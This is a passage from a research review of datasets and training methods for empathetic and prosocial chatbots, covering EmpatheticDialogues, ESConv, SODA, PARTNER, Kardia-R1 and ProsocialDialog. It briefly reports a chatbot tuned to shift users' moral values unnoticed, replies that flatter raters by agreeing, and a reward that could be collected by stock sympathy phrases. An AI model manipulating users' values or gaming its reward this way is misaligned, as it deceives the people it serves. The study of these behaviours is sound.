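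Suppose somebody posts, "Moved Dad into a care home today. Cried all the way back." A stranger replies, "I feel so sad for you. You must feel guilty about leaving him there. What happened? Maybe ring him tonight." An annotator would grade it roughly as follows:

- **Emotional reaction: 2.** "I feel so sad for you" names the emotion that the writer claims to feel.
- **Interpretation: 2.** "You must feel guilty" names a feeling that the post did not mention. "I understand how you feel" would get a 1.
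- **Exploration: 1.** "What happened?" would fit almost any post. "Are you worried that he blames you?" would get a 2.

"Maybe ring him tonight" adds nothing to a reply's grade, because the scheme does not count advice as empathy. The annotator also cannot check whether the writer of the post feels guilty or is just exhausted. The researchers acknowledge that the empathy a reply expresses can differ from the empathy its recipient perceives, but they considered it too risky to question people in distress. A developer who picked demonstrations by these grades alone would favour replies that name feelings confidently, and would have no reason to keep replies that help the person decide what to do next.

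Most of the graded replies would make poor demonstrations. Only 6% have a strong emotional reaction, 26% a strong interpretation and 15% a strong exploration of the other person's feelings, and 76% do not explore those feelings at all. Across 235,000 exchanges on TalkLife, most supporters did not become more empathetic with time. The grades are therefore useful for filtering out weak replies. Outside researchers can freely obtain only the Reddit part of the data, which has 3,081 pairs.

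### Counsellors, real and performed

Professional counsellors should give better demonstrations, but their sessions are confidential. AnnoMI therefore uses 133 performed demonstrations of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit.

Lahnala and colleagues reproduce a textbook example of the style. A patient has avoided exercise since a heart attack. He knows it would help and admits that avoiding it doesn't make much sense. The counsellor answers, "Like staying away from people so you won't be lonely." The remark shows that the counsellor has understood him, and it exposes the contradiction. Liu and colleagues left a similar technique, challenging, out of ESConv, and a model trained on EmpatheticDialogues would be unlikely to produce such a remark.

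AnnoMI is very small for a training dataset, and its sessions are performed, so nobody in them is in danger. PsyDial, a Chinese dataset of 2,382 conversations, instead keeps real counsellors' words and has a language model rewrite the client's side. This protects the clients, but it pairs the counsellors' replies with messages that no client wrote.

### When a model writes the demonstrations

*SODA* (Kim, Hessel and colleagues, 2022) has about 60 times as many conversations as EmpatheticDialogues, and all of SODA's were written by a language model. The process started from a database of short statements about social life, for example that moving closer to a goal requires taking a first step. A program turned each statement into a sentence about a named person ("Madeleine took the first step"). GPT-3.5, a language model made by OpenAI, expanded the sentence into a brief story, named another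 likely participant, such as a coach, and wrote a conversation between the two people. The model's conversations were dull without these starting points.

SODA contains 1,486,896 conversations, selected from 2.2 million that the researchers produced. They are general social chats rather than lessons in empathy, but about 385,000 start from somebody's emotional reaction to an event. These reactions include about 1,700 different descriptions of emotions. Human judges compared samples from SODA and BlendedSkillTalk and found SODA's conversations more natural, consistent and specific.

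Changing the demonstrator also has less obvious effects. The listeners in EmpatheticDialogues had to work out what a stranger was feeling. In SODA, GPT-3.5 writes both speakers' lines from a story it has been given, so the listener seldom has anything to find out. GPT-3.5 had also been trained on human preferences, so its replies may reflect whatever the human raters liked, including agreement.

Kim and colleagues filtered out the 4.3% of conversations that a safety classifier had marked as needing intervention, usually because they involved crimes or emergencies. This is a reasonable precaution for a public dataset, but it removes the conversations in which a kind person has to do more than sympathise. ProsocialDialog, discussed later in this report, is an attempt to supply demonstrations for some of them.

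Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, looked for what else goes missing. They compared ESConv with several model-written counselling datasets, and asked whether the supporter's behaviour helps to predict how the help-seeker will feel next. Their measure is the conditional mutual information:

I(Xₜ ; Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ)

Xₜ is the supporter's strategy in a given reply. Yₜ is the help-seeker's distress just before that reply (low, medium or high), and Yₜ₊₁ is their distress just after it. The result is how many bits of information the strategy adds about Yₜ₊₁ when Yₜ is already known. It is zero if the help-seeker would feel the same whatever the supporter did. The researchers also corrected for the stage of the conversation, because suggestions and relief both tend to come late, whether or not one causes the other.

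The corrected figure was 0.039 bits for ESConv and 0.007 for conversations written by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Explicit instructions to make each turn respond to the last raised GPT-4o's figure only to 0.013, and three newer models did no better at closing the gap. Human supporters' strategies also hardly determine what happens next, since a variable with three levels can carry up to 1.58 bits. But the difference matters for imitation, because a model trained on the artificial conversations can learn that people feel better towards the end without learning which replies helped them.

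The model-written counsellors also used a narrower range of techniques. In PsychEval, a Chinese dataset written by GPT-5, questions and suggestions made up 94% of their turns. Most of the artificial datasets contained almost no self-disclosure, which is arguably an improvement for a chatbot. The endings varied with the method. The client ended in a positive mood in 88% of conversations in one dataset and 7% in another, compared with 67% in ESConv.

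These comparisons have two weaknesses. A language model assigned all the emotion labels, and ESConv, the only fully human dataset in the study, had already passed through a filter that favoured conversations that ended happily. Still, Gong and colleagues found a fault that rating single replies would not reveal.

### Which empathy, and whose

Researchers still use the older human datasets, so choices made in 2018 or 2021 continue to matter. *FiSMiness* (2025) builds a method for emotional-support chatbots on ESConv, and *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* uses Welivita and Pu's labels for EmpatheticDialogues. Gong and colleagues chose ESConv as their main human reference in 2026.

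These datasets are hard to combine because, as Lahnala and colleagues warn, they differ in what they treat as empathy as well as in their topics. The reply "Maybe ring him tonight" gets no credit under EPITOME but uses a recognised strategy in ESConv. A developer who pools the two has to decide whether such a reply demonstrates the trait. Lahnala and colleagues found that some papers adopt whatever definition came with the data.

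The range of demonstrators is also narrow. EmpatheticDialogues comes entirely from workers in the United States. SODA is in English, and Kim and colleagues drew its characters' names from American social security records. The names have some ethnic variety, but changing a name does not change how a character consoles a friend. Mandarin counselling datasets exist, but Gong and colleagues had to machine-translate them before labelling and caution that this may have blurred emotional distinctions.

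We can't tell from these facts how a chatbot will treat a user in Seoul or Cairo. In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) tested the behavior of four general-purpose models directly. They took 300 real accounts of emotional experiences and attributed them to users with 315 combinations of age, gender and culture. Each model then named the emotion and wrote a reply, which the researchers scored with EPITOME. When culture was the only detail given, all four models showed less empathy, on both tasks, to users from the "Confucian" group of countries than to any other group. Combining several details often weakened these effects and sometimes reversed them.

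The experiment does not trace the difference to any training data. A lower score also need not mean a worse reply, because EPITOME gives higher scores to replies that name feelings openly, which some people find comforting and others intrusive. Malik and colleagues also report that the models did badly at the basic task of supplying the missing emotion word in an account. They matched the original label only 12% to 18% of the time, although they could answer with any word.

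The main datasets compare as follows:

| Dataset | Demonstrator | Size | Application area | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues | US crowdworkers told to be empathetic | 24,850 conversations | General chat | Very short; almost no disapproval or advice |
| BlendedSkillTalk | Crowdworkers, half of them with model suggestions | About 6,800 conversations | General chat | Little serious distress or conflict |
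| ESConv | Crowdworkers who passed a tutorial | 1,053 conversations (1,300 in a later version) | Emotional support | No training in challenging false beliefs |
| EPITOME | Untrained forum users | 10,143 graded replies | Peer support | Mostly weak empathy; no credit for advice |
| AnnoMI | Performers of counselling sessions | 133 conversations | Counselling | Very small; no real clients |
| PsyDial | Real counsellors, with model-written clients | 2,382 conversations | Counselling in Chinese | Replies answer messages that no client wrote |
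| SODA | GPT-3.5 | 1,486,896 conversations | General chat | Crimes and emergencies filtered out |

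## Experiments that train for empathy alone

Rashkin and colleagues ran the basic experiment on EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset they had just built. They took models already trained to predict replies on Reddit, fine-tuned them on about 80% of the dataset and tested them on another 10%. They kept all of each speaker's situations in the same part of the data, so a model could not score well by remembering a story from training.

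### Fine-tuning on EmpatheticDialogues

Their generative model writes its own replies. Training it on Reddit data took two days with 32 graphics processors, and fine-tuning took another hour with one. Raters gave its replies an average of 2.31 out of 5 for empathy before fine-tuning and 3.25 afterwards, so an hour of imitation closed half the gap to the human listeners' 4.19. The researchers had trained the Reddit-only version for slightly longer than the fine-tuned one to rule out extra training as the explanation.

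Some of this gain in empathy probably reflects replies that simply kept to the subject better. Their relevance scores rose even more, from 2.21 to 3.33, and a reply that ignores what somebody has said can hardly show an understanding of their feelings. Size mattered less than data, at least at this scale. A slightly larger generative model trained only on Reddit scored 2.84 for empathy, below the smaller model after fine-tuning.

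The researchers also tested retrieval models, which pick a reply from a stored set. Some of these used BERT, a larger language model already trained on books and Wikipedia. The main empathy ratings are below, each with a standard error (the typical chance error in an average) of about 0.1.

| Version | Generative | Retrieval | Retrieval with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit training only | 2.31 | 2.82 | 3.06 |
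| Reddit training, store of empathetic replies | – | 3.45 | 3.43 |
| Fine-tuned, store of Reddit replies | – | 2.51 | 2.90 |
| Fine-tuned (store of empathetic replies) | 3.25 | 3.76 | 3.71 |
| Fine-tuned, with a predicted emotion word | 3.16 | 3.44 | 3.93 |
| Fine-tuned, with a predicted topic word | 3.09 | 3.72 | 4.03 |
| Human listeners | 4.19 | 4.19 | 4.19 |

Two-thirds of the retrieval model's improvement came from having empathetic replies to choose from. Adding a store of these replies raised its rating from 2.82 to 3.45 without any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning it as well raised the rating to 3.76. When the fine-tuned model had to choose from Reddit comments instead, it scored 2.51, slightly worse than before fine-tuning. That drop could be chance, but a model that had learned to recognise kindness should have found kinder comments among the million available, and there is no sign in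 the ratings that it did.

### An emotion word in front of the message

Rashkin and colleagues then tried to improve the models by using a separate classifier to predict the speaker's emotion and putting that word in front of the text, so that "I finally got promoted!" became "proud I finally got promoted!" They fine-tuned the models on text labelled in this way. To test whether less relevant information would also help, they repeated the experiment with a topic classifier trained on internet newsgroup posts.

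With BERT, the emotion word raised the empathy rating from 3.71 to 3.93, and the topic word raised it to 4.03. The difference between the two words could easily be due to chance, so the topic word was not necessarily better. But if the models had been failing because they could not identify people's emotions, the emotion word should have helped more than a newsgroup topic.

Results from the other versions cast doubt on whether either label has a real effect. Adding the emotion word lowered the ordinary retrieval model's rating from 3.76 to 3.44. With BERT, adding the classifier's three best guesses at the emotion gave 3.73, and adding its five best gave 4.08. It is hard to see why one guess should help, three should not and five should help most. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that larger models may make better use of the labels, but say this needs more experiments. Chance is an equally good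 explanation, since they tried many versions and collected only about 100 ratings for each.

These scores also suggest that a brief expression of sympathy can rate almost as high as a human listener's reply for understanding somebody's feelings, even when it fits the conversation noticeably less well. The BERT model with a topic word came within 0.16 of the human listeners for empathy, a gap that chance could explain. For relevance it scored 3.98 and they scored 4.55, which is a clear difference.

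A good average can also hide a very bad reply. Rashkin and colleagues gave their generative models the message "Someone came to my door with a gun the other day." The Reddit-only model replied, "I'm not sure if you're joking or not." The fine-tuned model did much better with "Oh no! What did you do?", but the version with topic words replied, "I'm glad to hear that."

A kind listener might well give this last reply, but only to somebody with good news. The model had learned the phrase without reliably learning when to use it. Its average empathy rating was 3.09, only 0.16 below that of the plain fine-tuned model. One reply that scores 1 instead of 4 lowers the average of 100 ratings by 0.03, so a rare failure of this kind would barely change it. Anyone considering such a model for frightened users would need to look at its worst replies as well as its average rating.

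In their one test outside their own dataset, the researchers used retrieval models that had to pick the true next message from 100 candidates. Fine-tuning raised the ordinary model's accuracy on EmpatheticDialogues from 43% to 57%. Accuracy also rose from 39% to 45% on DailyDialog, a collection of practice conversations for learners of English, but fell from 59% to 56% on Reddit. The training therefore carried over to another set of polite conversations, but this is weak evidence about empathy, because the test measures prediction, and the true next message in DailyDialog may be an order in a restaurant.

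### Building emotions into the model

Other researchers kept the same demonstrations but changed the model's structure. Lin, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *MoEL*, argued that a model with a single decoder (the part that produces the reply) tends towards generic responses because the decoder has to handle every emotion. They gave their model a separate decoder, or "listener", for each of the 32 emotions in EmpatheticDialogues, plus a shared one. It works in three steps:

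1. An encoder reads the conversation and gives each emotion i a probability pᵢ.
2. Every listener processes the conversation in its own way. If Vᵢ is the output of the listener for emotion i and V₀ is the output of the shared listener, the model combines them as V = V₀ + Σᵢ pᵢVᵢ.
3. A final decoder, the "meta-listener", turns V into words.

If the encoder gives a 70% probability that the speaker is sad and 30% that they are lonely, the sad listener has a little over twice the influence of the lonely one. The listeners' replies differ clearly when shown separately. After a speaker described trying to cheer up a friend's baby after a fall, the caring listener replied that this was "really nice of you", while the terrified listener replied, "oh wow! that must have been so scary."

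MoEL scored 3.44 for empathy, compared with 3.36 for a single-decoder model that also learned to predict emotions. Human replies scored 3.93. In direct comparisons, judges preferred MoEL 37% of the time and the simpler model 33% of the time, and called the rest ties. The 32 extra decoders therefore made very little difference. One reason may be that MoEL's top emotion prediction was right only 38% of the time, partly because the dataset treats "annoyed", "angry" and "furious" as separate emotions.

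In *MIME*, Majumder, Hong and colleagues (2020) replaced the 32 listeners with two groups of emotions, 13 positive and 19 negative, which they sorted by intuition. They assumed that an empathetic reply partly mimics the speaker's emotion, so a reply to good news should be mostly positive, while a reply to bad news should share some of the sadness but add some hope. MIME prepares one version of the conversation adjusted to reflect emotions from the speaker's group and another adjusted to reflect emotions from the opposite group, and learns how much of each to use. It also includes some randomness so that it does not always produce the same stock reply.

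MIME scored 3.87 for empathy, and MoEL scored 3.71 in the same test. MoEL had scored 3.44 in its own paper, and its rating was 0.27 higher here apparently because different people judged a different sample of replies. Ratings from separate studies are therefore not comparable, and the same people need to rate a new model and the models it is compared with.

Majumder and colleagues also removed parts of MIME to see which ones mattered. Removing mimicry lowered the empathy rating from 3.87 to 3.67, and removing the division into positive and negative emotions as well lowered it to 3.14. Much of the benefit therefore came from distinguishing good news from bad. Models could fail at even this modest task, as when a speaker reported the end of an eight-year relationship and MoEL replied that it "must have been very exciting!"

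One weakness of mimicry as a model of kindness is that it pushes MIME towards sharing a feeling even when a friend would question it. In the test data, a speaker was jealous of a friend who earned $200,000 a year as a surgeon. MIME replied, "i would be so jealous!" The human listener had told the speaker not to be jealous, because surgery is a stressful job. Both replies respond to the feeling, but only the listener's might have made the speaker less jealous.

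### Rewarding replies instead of copying them

All these models learned by copying what a listener had written. In *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021) wanted to improve replies that people had already written on TalkLife. Training a model to copy expert rewrites would have required a large set of poor replies paired with better versions, but their six clinical psychology students produced only 180 pairs, which the researchers kept for evaluation. So they used reinforcement learning instead, in which a model tries something, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one.

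Their system, PARTNER, reads a post and a peer supporter's reply, chooses a place in the reply, and inserts or replaces a sentence there. It can also stop. PARTNER first learned from a kind of reversed demonstration: the researchers deleted the most empathetic sentences from good replies and trained the model to put them back. In the second stage, each edit received the reward

r = rₑ + 10r_f + 0.1r_c + 0.1rₘ

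The first term, rₑ, is the change in the reply's empathy on a scale from 0 to 6. It comes from a classifier that applies the EPITOME scheme described in the previous section and is right about 80% of the time. The other terms reward fluency (r_f), coherence with the rest of the reply (r_c), and wording that is specific to the post (rₘ). Without them, the model could collect its reward by adding "I understand how you feel" to everything. Training then minimises

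J = −(r − b)(log p₁ + log p₂)

p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the place it chose, p₂ is the probability it gave to the new sentence, and b is the average of the last 100 rewards. The formula resembles the imitation loss from the start of this report, with two changes. The sentence now comes from the model instead of a human demonstrator, and r − b determines what the model learns from it. An edit that earns more than the recent average becomes more probable, and one that earns less becomes less probable.

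PARTNER raised replies by an average of 1.64 points on the empathy scale, compared with 1.21 for MIME. MIME was at a disadvantage because it was trained on casual chats and did not use the supporter's original reply. More importantly, the classifier that scored the results had also supplied PARTNER's reward, so PARTNER had been trained to score well on it. Better evidence comes from experts in clinical psychology who compared the systems' rewrites and also preferred PARTNER's for empathy, specificity and fluency.

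The paper's main example shows what this reward can encourage. A person writes, "I can't deal with this part of my bipolar. I need help." A supporter tells them not to worry and to try to relax, and asks whether there is anyone they can talk to. The improved version begins, "Being Manic is no fun. It's scary!" This is warmer, but the person did not mention mania and might have been describing depression, the other side of bipolar disorder. EPITOME gives credit for the guess whether or not it is right. The improved version also keeps "Try to relax", which is poor advice for someone who has just said they can't cope.

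Sharma and colleagues removed posts containing certain unsafe phrases, such as references to suicide, from both training and analysis. This was a sensible precaution because a bad reply could be deadly, but the results therefore provide little evidence about the most serious cases.

### A language model as the judge

Recent systems use a language model as the judge and give it written criteria. *Kardia-R1* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) combined this approach with imitation. It attached the emotional situations from EmpatheticDialogues to 671 real profiles from a forum about personality types. GPT-4o then played the user, the supporter and a critic that could send the supporter's reply back for revision up to five times. This produced 22,080 conversations averaging about eight exchanges each, far longer than those in EmpatheticDialogues.

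Each supporter's turn has four parts: a summary of what the user means, some reasoning about it, an emotion word and the reply itself. The researchers fine-tuned small models on the easier conversations, then used reinforcement learning on the harder ones. The reward was the average of three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- **Format.** The model gets full marks if it produces all four parts correctly.
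- **Emotion.** The model gets 1 if its emotion word matches the label and 0 if it does not.
- **Quality.** Qwen3-8B, another language model, judges the reply for relevance, fluency, empathy, consistency with the profile, and safety.

If the five quality criteria count equally, empathy makes up only a fifteenth of the total reward. Because the reward also covers other qualities, it is harder for a model to raise its score by becoming gushing or reckless, but most of the training is for something other than empathy.

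For each message, the model writes eight candidate replies. A reply's advantage is A = (r − μ)/σ, where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.1, a reply with a reward of 0.75 has an advantage of 1.5, so training makes it more probable. A penalty discourages large departures from the fine-tuned model.

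Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the finished models. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four small models they trained, scored 2.59 out of 5 for empathy before training. Fine-tuning raised this to 3.74, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 3.79, so about 96% of the improvement came from imitation during fine-tuning. In the other three models, reinforcement learning added between 0.02 and 0.08 points. It improved consistency with the user's profile more, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score from 4.39 to 4.64.

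Although these gains were small, the choice of reward mattered. When the researchers replaced their reward with one from a general-purpose model of human preferences, Qwen2.5-7B's empathy score fell to 3.10, well below its score after fine-tuning alone. The smallest model, Gemma-2B, showed no such drop. Preference training can evidently undo some of what a model has learned from demonstrations, at least when the reward model was not designed for empathy.

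The emotion score has a problem that goes back to EmpatheticDialogues, where several labels may fit the same story. In one of the paper's examples, a married woman has turned down advances from her friend's boyfriend. The listed emotion is "caring". GPT-4o also answers "caring", while Kardia-R1 answers "faithful". Yuan and colleagues praise Kardia-R1's answer as a better grasp of the situation, and they may be right, but their reward would have given that answer zero.

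Three psychology experts compared replies in 160 cases and preferred the trained model to both GPT-4o and a specialised counselling model, especially for empathy and relevance. If the experts could not settle a disagreement, a language model made the final decision. The experts had not taken part in the conversations, in which GPT-4o played the users. The test profiles were new to the model, but the conversations came from the same process as the training data, and Yuan and colleagues report no results on any other dataset or task. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn this style of support very well, but not whether it would keep the style, or still respond sensibly, when a real person changed the subject.

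### Looking for emotions inside a model

Ratings of replies cannot show whether a model has recognised a feeling or has only produced a suitable phrase. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) studied this by examining the inside of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose chat model. The model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as lists of numbers. The researchers gave it 4,000 descriptions of situations from EmpatheticDialogues, 400 for each of ten emotions, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the emotion from the numbers in a given layer.

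At the eleventh of 28 layers, the probe identified the right emotion for 63.6% of the 800 descriptions held back for testing. Guessing would get 10% right, and a classifier based only on which words a description contains got 54.6%. Using the model's internal numbers therefore gave a real but limited advantage over the word-based classifier, about 72 more correct answers out of 800. Much of the probe's success may come from vocabulary.

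Some of the errors come from emotion labels that are hard to tell apart. In a separate test on pairs of emotions, probes distinguished "lonely" from "furious" almost perfectly but were only 60% accurate on "afraid" and "terrified", where guessing would get 50%. The word-based classifier did no worse on that pair. People would probably struggle with it too, because the words differ in degree and each speaker chose their own word.

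Bollepally and colleagues also had the model write 200 replies and measured how strongly the numbers for each message and reply pointed towards the speaker's emotion. On average, the reply pointed towards it about half as strongly as the message did. The drop was largest for "furious" and "angry", while replies to grateful people expressed gratitude more strongly than the messages did. MIME's designers would have wanted more mirroring. But a furious person may need a calm answer, and the researchers didn't have people judge the quality of the replies. They had also told the model to act as a medical assistant, which may have made it calmer.

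A probe can show that a model contains information about an emotion, but not that the model uses it when writing a reply. Bollepally and colleagues suggest testing this by altering the model's internal numbers and checking whether the reply changes. They studied only one model and did not fine-tune it, so their results don't show what training on demonstrations of empathy adds. Running the same probe before and after fine-tuning on EmpatheticDialogues would help to show whether imitating kind listeners makes a model better at recognising fear, or only at producing sympathetic phrases such as "Oh no!"

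## Experiments that train chatbots to object to harmful conduct

The experiments in the previous section mostly tested models' replies to people who deserved some sympathy. Kim and colleagues built ProsocialDialog for harder cases, such as a user who saw somebody overdose and told nobody. A good chatbot has to object to what that user did, but the large dialogue datasets of the time contained few objections for it to imitate.

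### Building ProsocialDialog

Asking people to write cruel or dangerous remarks could distress them. Kim and colleagues therefore had GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, play the wrongdoer, while crowdworkers wrote the objections. The process had six steps:

1. The researchers took short descriptions of bad behaviour from three existing datasets. Social Chemistry, which pairs everyday situations with social norms, supplied 62%. A collection of prejudiced posts from social media supplied 21%, and ETHICS supplied 17%.
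2. GPT-3 turned each description into an opening remark, such as "I'm not going to get treatment for my sick child". It then wrote a question asking the speaker to explain, and the speaker's answer.
3. A worker picked one or two rules of thumb from a list or wrote new ones. A rule of thumb is a one-sentence social norm, such as "You should look out for others". Workers wrote about 60% of the rules themselves.
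4. The worker wrote a reply to guide the speaker towards the rule.
5. GPT-3 answered as the wrongdoer, and a worker objected again, for a total of up to six messages.
6. Workers corrected earlier messages as they went along. Three more then checked each dialogue for incoherent or harsh replies. The researchers sent 13.9% of dialogues back for rewriting after the first check and 3.5% after the second.

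Kim and colleagues took three principles for these conversations from research on persuasion: ask a question before criticising, show empathy when pushing back, and suggest something better to do.

Three workers also labelled each of the wrongdoer's messages "casual", "needs caution" or "needs intervention". The last label covers emergencies and other situations where a person, not just a chatbot, has to act. If even one worker chose "needs intervention", the message got that label. Otherwise, the label recorded how many of the three had voted for caution. Agreement between workers was 0.49 on a scale (Krippendorff's alpha) where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues call this good, but the workers still disagreed a lot about what counts as misconduct.

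The finished dataset has 58,137 dialogues, more than twice as many as EmpatheticDialogues, and 160,295 different rules of thumb.

### A rule before the reply

Kim and colleagues trained two models on this data. Canary reads a conversation, c, and produces a safety label, s, and one or more rules of thumb, r. It learns the probability p(s, r | c). For a conversation about a prank call to the emergency services, it might produce "needs caution" and "It is wrong to call 911 just for fun." The best version of Canary started from a model that had already learned from 1.7 million everyday moral judgments. It chose the right label 77.1% of the time, compared with 72.8% for a fine-tuned version of BERT.

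Prost is the chatbot. It writes a rule first and then a reply, u, so it learns

p(u, r | c) = p(r | c) × p(u | r, c)

The first factor is the probability of the rule given the conversation, and the second is the probability of the reply given the conversation and the rule. Training uses the same next-word loss as ordinary imitation, but the text to copy now includes the rule behind the worker's reply. This partly addresses the problem that one reply can fit several rules. However, the model's reply is not guaranteed to follow from the rule it has just produced.

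For comparison, the researchers trained a second version of Prost that writes only the reply. They mixed ProsocialDialog with six other datasets, including EmpatheticDialogues, because they expected a chatbot trained on ProsocialDialog alone to become "negativity-prone".

### Familiar and unfamiliar wrongdoing

Human judges compared replies to 400 conversations from ProsocialDialog's test set. The table shows how often the judges preferred the version of Prost that writes a rule first. The remaining votes were ties.

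| Compared with | Prost more prosocial | Other more prosocial | Prost better overall | Other better overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prost, reply only | 17.1% | 12.9% | 29.6% | 21.9% |
| DialoGPT, fine-tuned on the same data | 28.3% | 10.5% | 40.2% | 19.8% |
| Instruct GPT-3 | 51.9% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 20.2% |
| GPT-3 | 63.4% | 9.3% | 75.2% | 10.7% |

The two GPT-3 models were at a disadvantage, which makes the large wins over them less impressive. Neither had trained on ProsocialDialog, and their prompt described only a conversation between two speakers, with no instruction to object. DialoGPT, an older chatbot model, came much closer after the same training. Writing the rule first made little difference here.

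Kim and colleagues ran an out-of-domain test using offensive Reddit remarks from the ToxiChat dataset. Automated classifiers judged whether each chatbot reply agreed or disagreed with the remark and whether the reply was itself offensive.

| Model | Disagrees | Agrees | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 11.2% | 18.6% | 41.0% |
| Instruct GPT-3 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| BlenderBot | 14.0% | 24.2% | 19.6% |
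| Prost, reply only | 14.8% | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Prost, rule and reply | 38.7% | 4.6% | 19.3% |

Comparing BlenderBot with Prost is most useful because both started from the same Reddit-trained model. The reply-only version of Prost agreed with offensive remarks far less often than BlenderBot, but disagreed only slightly more often. It had mostly learned to stay neutral, which a bigot may well take as consent. Only the version that wrote a rule before replying disagreed much more often than BlenderBot. Writing the rule seems to have made a large difference on unfamiliar material, though it made little on familiar material.

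That conclusion depends on the classifiers. Kim and colleagues think the 19.3% for offensiveness includes many false alarms, because a sentence rejecting a slur often repeats it. If the offensiveness classifier handles negation badly, the disagreement classifier may have faults too. Human ratings would have settled the question. ToxiChat is also not very different from ProsocialDialog, since it comes from Reddit, as do some of the prejudiced posts used to build ProsocialDialog.

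Canary can also guide a model that has never trained on ProsocialDialog. The researchers added its rules to GPT-3's prompt and said that the second speaker was "trying to gently explain" them. Judges preferred the guided replies two to three times as often as the unguided ones, both for prosociality and overall. Replies guided by Canary's rules also beat those guided by irrelevant or random rules, by 55.7% to 28.4%, so the improvement didn't come merely from telling GPT-3 to explain a rule. However, the test used only conversations that Canary had flagged as problematic, so it didn't measure how annoying Canary would be when it mistakes an innocent remark for a bad one, which Kim and colleagues say it sometimes does.

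### Steering words and changing the subject

Two methods from 2020 try to make a model's output acceptable without demonstrations of anyone objecting. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GEDI*, use a small model to influence the word choices of a larger one. The small model, GeDi, has learned to predict text of two opposite kinds, such as toxic and non-toxic. Leaving out an adjustment for length, and treating the two kinds as equally common, it works as follows:

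P_G(c | h, x) = P_G(h, x | c) / [P_G(h, x | c) + P_G(h, x | c̄)]

P(x | h, c) ∝ P_LM(x | h) × P_G(c | h, x)^ω

Here h is the text so far, x is a candidate for the next word, c is the wanted kind of text, and c̄ is the unwanted kind. The first line gives GeDi's estimate of the probability that the text will be of the wanted kind if x comes next. The second multiplies the large model's own probability for x, P_LM, by that estimate raised to a power ω greater than 1, which increases the estimate's influence on the choice of word.

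Suppose the text so far is "You are", and the large model gives "useless" a probability of 0.3 as the next word and "tired" 0.2. GeDi estimates the probability that the text is non-toxic as 0.1 with "useless" and 0.9 with "tired". With ω = 2, the scores are 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.003 and 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.162, so "tired" becomes 54 times as likely as "useless".

Because GeDi compares two kinds of text from the same source, whatever they have in common largely cancels out. Krause and colleagues trained a small GeDi model on positive and negative film reviews, then used it to guide a larger model in continuing passages from books. The continuations' positivity rating rose from 3.18 to 3.65 out of 5, and only 2% of them resembled film reviews, compared with 61% when the small model wrote the continuations itself. A positive tone is much simpler than a virtue, but the result suggests that contrasting examples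 can help separate a quality from the setting in which a model learned it.

GeDi also reduced the average toxicity of the larger model's text from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, with no loss of linguistic quality. It would do little to stop a chatbot from telling the user who ignored an overdose "I'm sure you did what you could", which condones the behaviour but contains no toxic words. Krause and colleagues suggest that steering towards positivity could make models friendlier, but this might also make them more likely to condone harmful conduct.

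In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) added a filter to BlenderBot. A classifier checks the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If it flags either, the chatbot says "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" and thanks the user for talking, or it proposes a new subject from a list of 1,087. The researchers also tried adding changes of subject to the training data. In one example a user writes, "I hate everyone. Acceptable?", and the reply the chatbot is trained to imitate suggests talking about Party City, a chain of party shops.

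Filtering replies works well to stop a chatbot from being abusive. When BlenderBot was tested on 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, 55% of its replies were safe without a filter, 87.2% with a standard classifier as the filter, and 94.4% with a classifier trained on similar provocations. Neither filter made conversations significantly less engaging.

Changing the subject works less well as a way to respond to people. One model trained to do this changed the subject in 66.1% of its replies to Reddit conversations, but in only 0.2% of its replies to friendly chats between crowdworkers. Kim and colleagues object that such evasions disrupt conversation and may shut out people who want to talk about race or gender. A change of subject is also an inadequate reply to someone who has just left a person to die.

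### Whose norms the chatbot learns

Having a chatbot change the subject has the advantage of committing the developer to few moral views, whereas ProsocialDialog contains many. Those views come from 212 workers in the United States and Canada. Of those who answered a survey, 73% were white, 62% had no religion, and 62% leaned liberal, compared with 20% who leaned conservative.

In one sample dialogue, a speaker has told their child that there are monsters under the bed. Most people would accept the worker's objection to the lie. But the worker also says that it is not appropriate for the child to sleep with the parent, which would surprise parents in Japan, where sharing a bed with a small child is common.

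In another, more troubling sample, a speaker wants to cut ties with a grandmother and an aunt who shut them out after an abortion. Only one of the three labellers thought the opening message needed caution, but the worker still replies that family should be there for one another "no matter what". When the speaker explains that these relatives threw them into the street, the worker is sorry to hear it and recommends forgiveness. Workers could reply freely if they saw nothing wrong with a message, so this one evidently found something to object to. The first speaker is meant to be the wrongdoer in this format, which seems to have led a well-meaning worker to correct the injured party.

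Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a crowd's opinion is not the same as moral correctness and may favour majorities over minorities. In response, they released every worker's safety labels and included rules that reject prejudice against minorities. They also kept Canary separate from Prost, so that developers can update the rules without retraining the chatbot. Separating the two is the best of these responses, because critics can read and replace a rule written in plain words far more easily than a norm implicit in thousands of replies. Somebody still has to choose the new rules, and the researchers don't settle what happens when a chatbot guides users by rules those users don't share.

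The choice matters because people may follow a chatbot's moral advice without examining it. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), participants followed advice no more readily when it came with reasons. The same was true when they thought the advice came from a moral adviser, so people don't follow unexplained advice only from chatbots. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot tuned to shift people's moral judgments. The 53 participants found this chatbot about as likeable and convincing as an untuned one, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the attempt.

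### Objecting without lecturing

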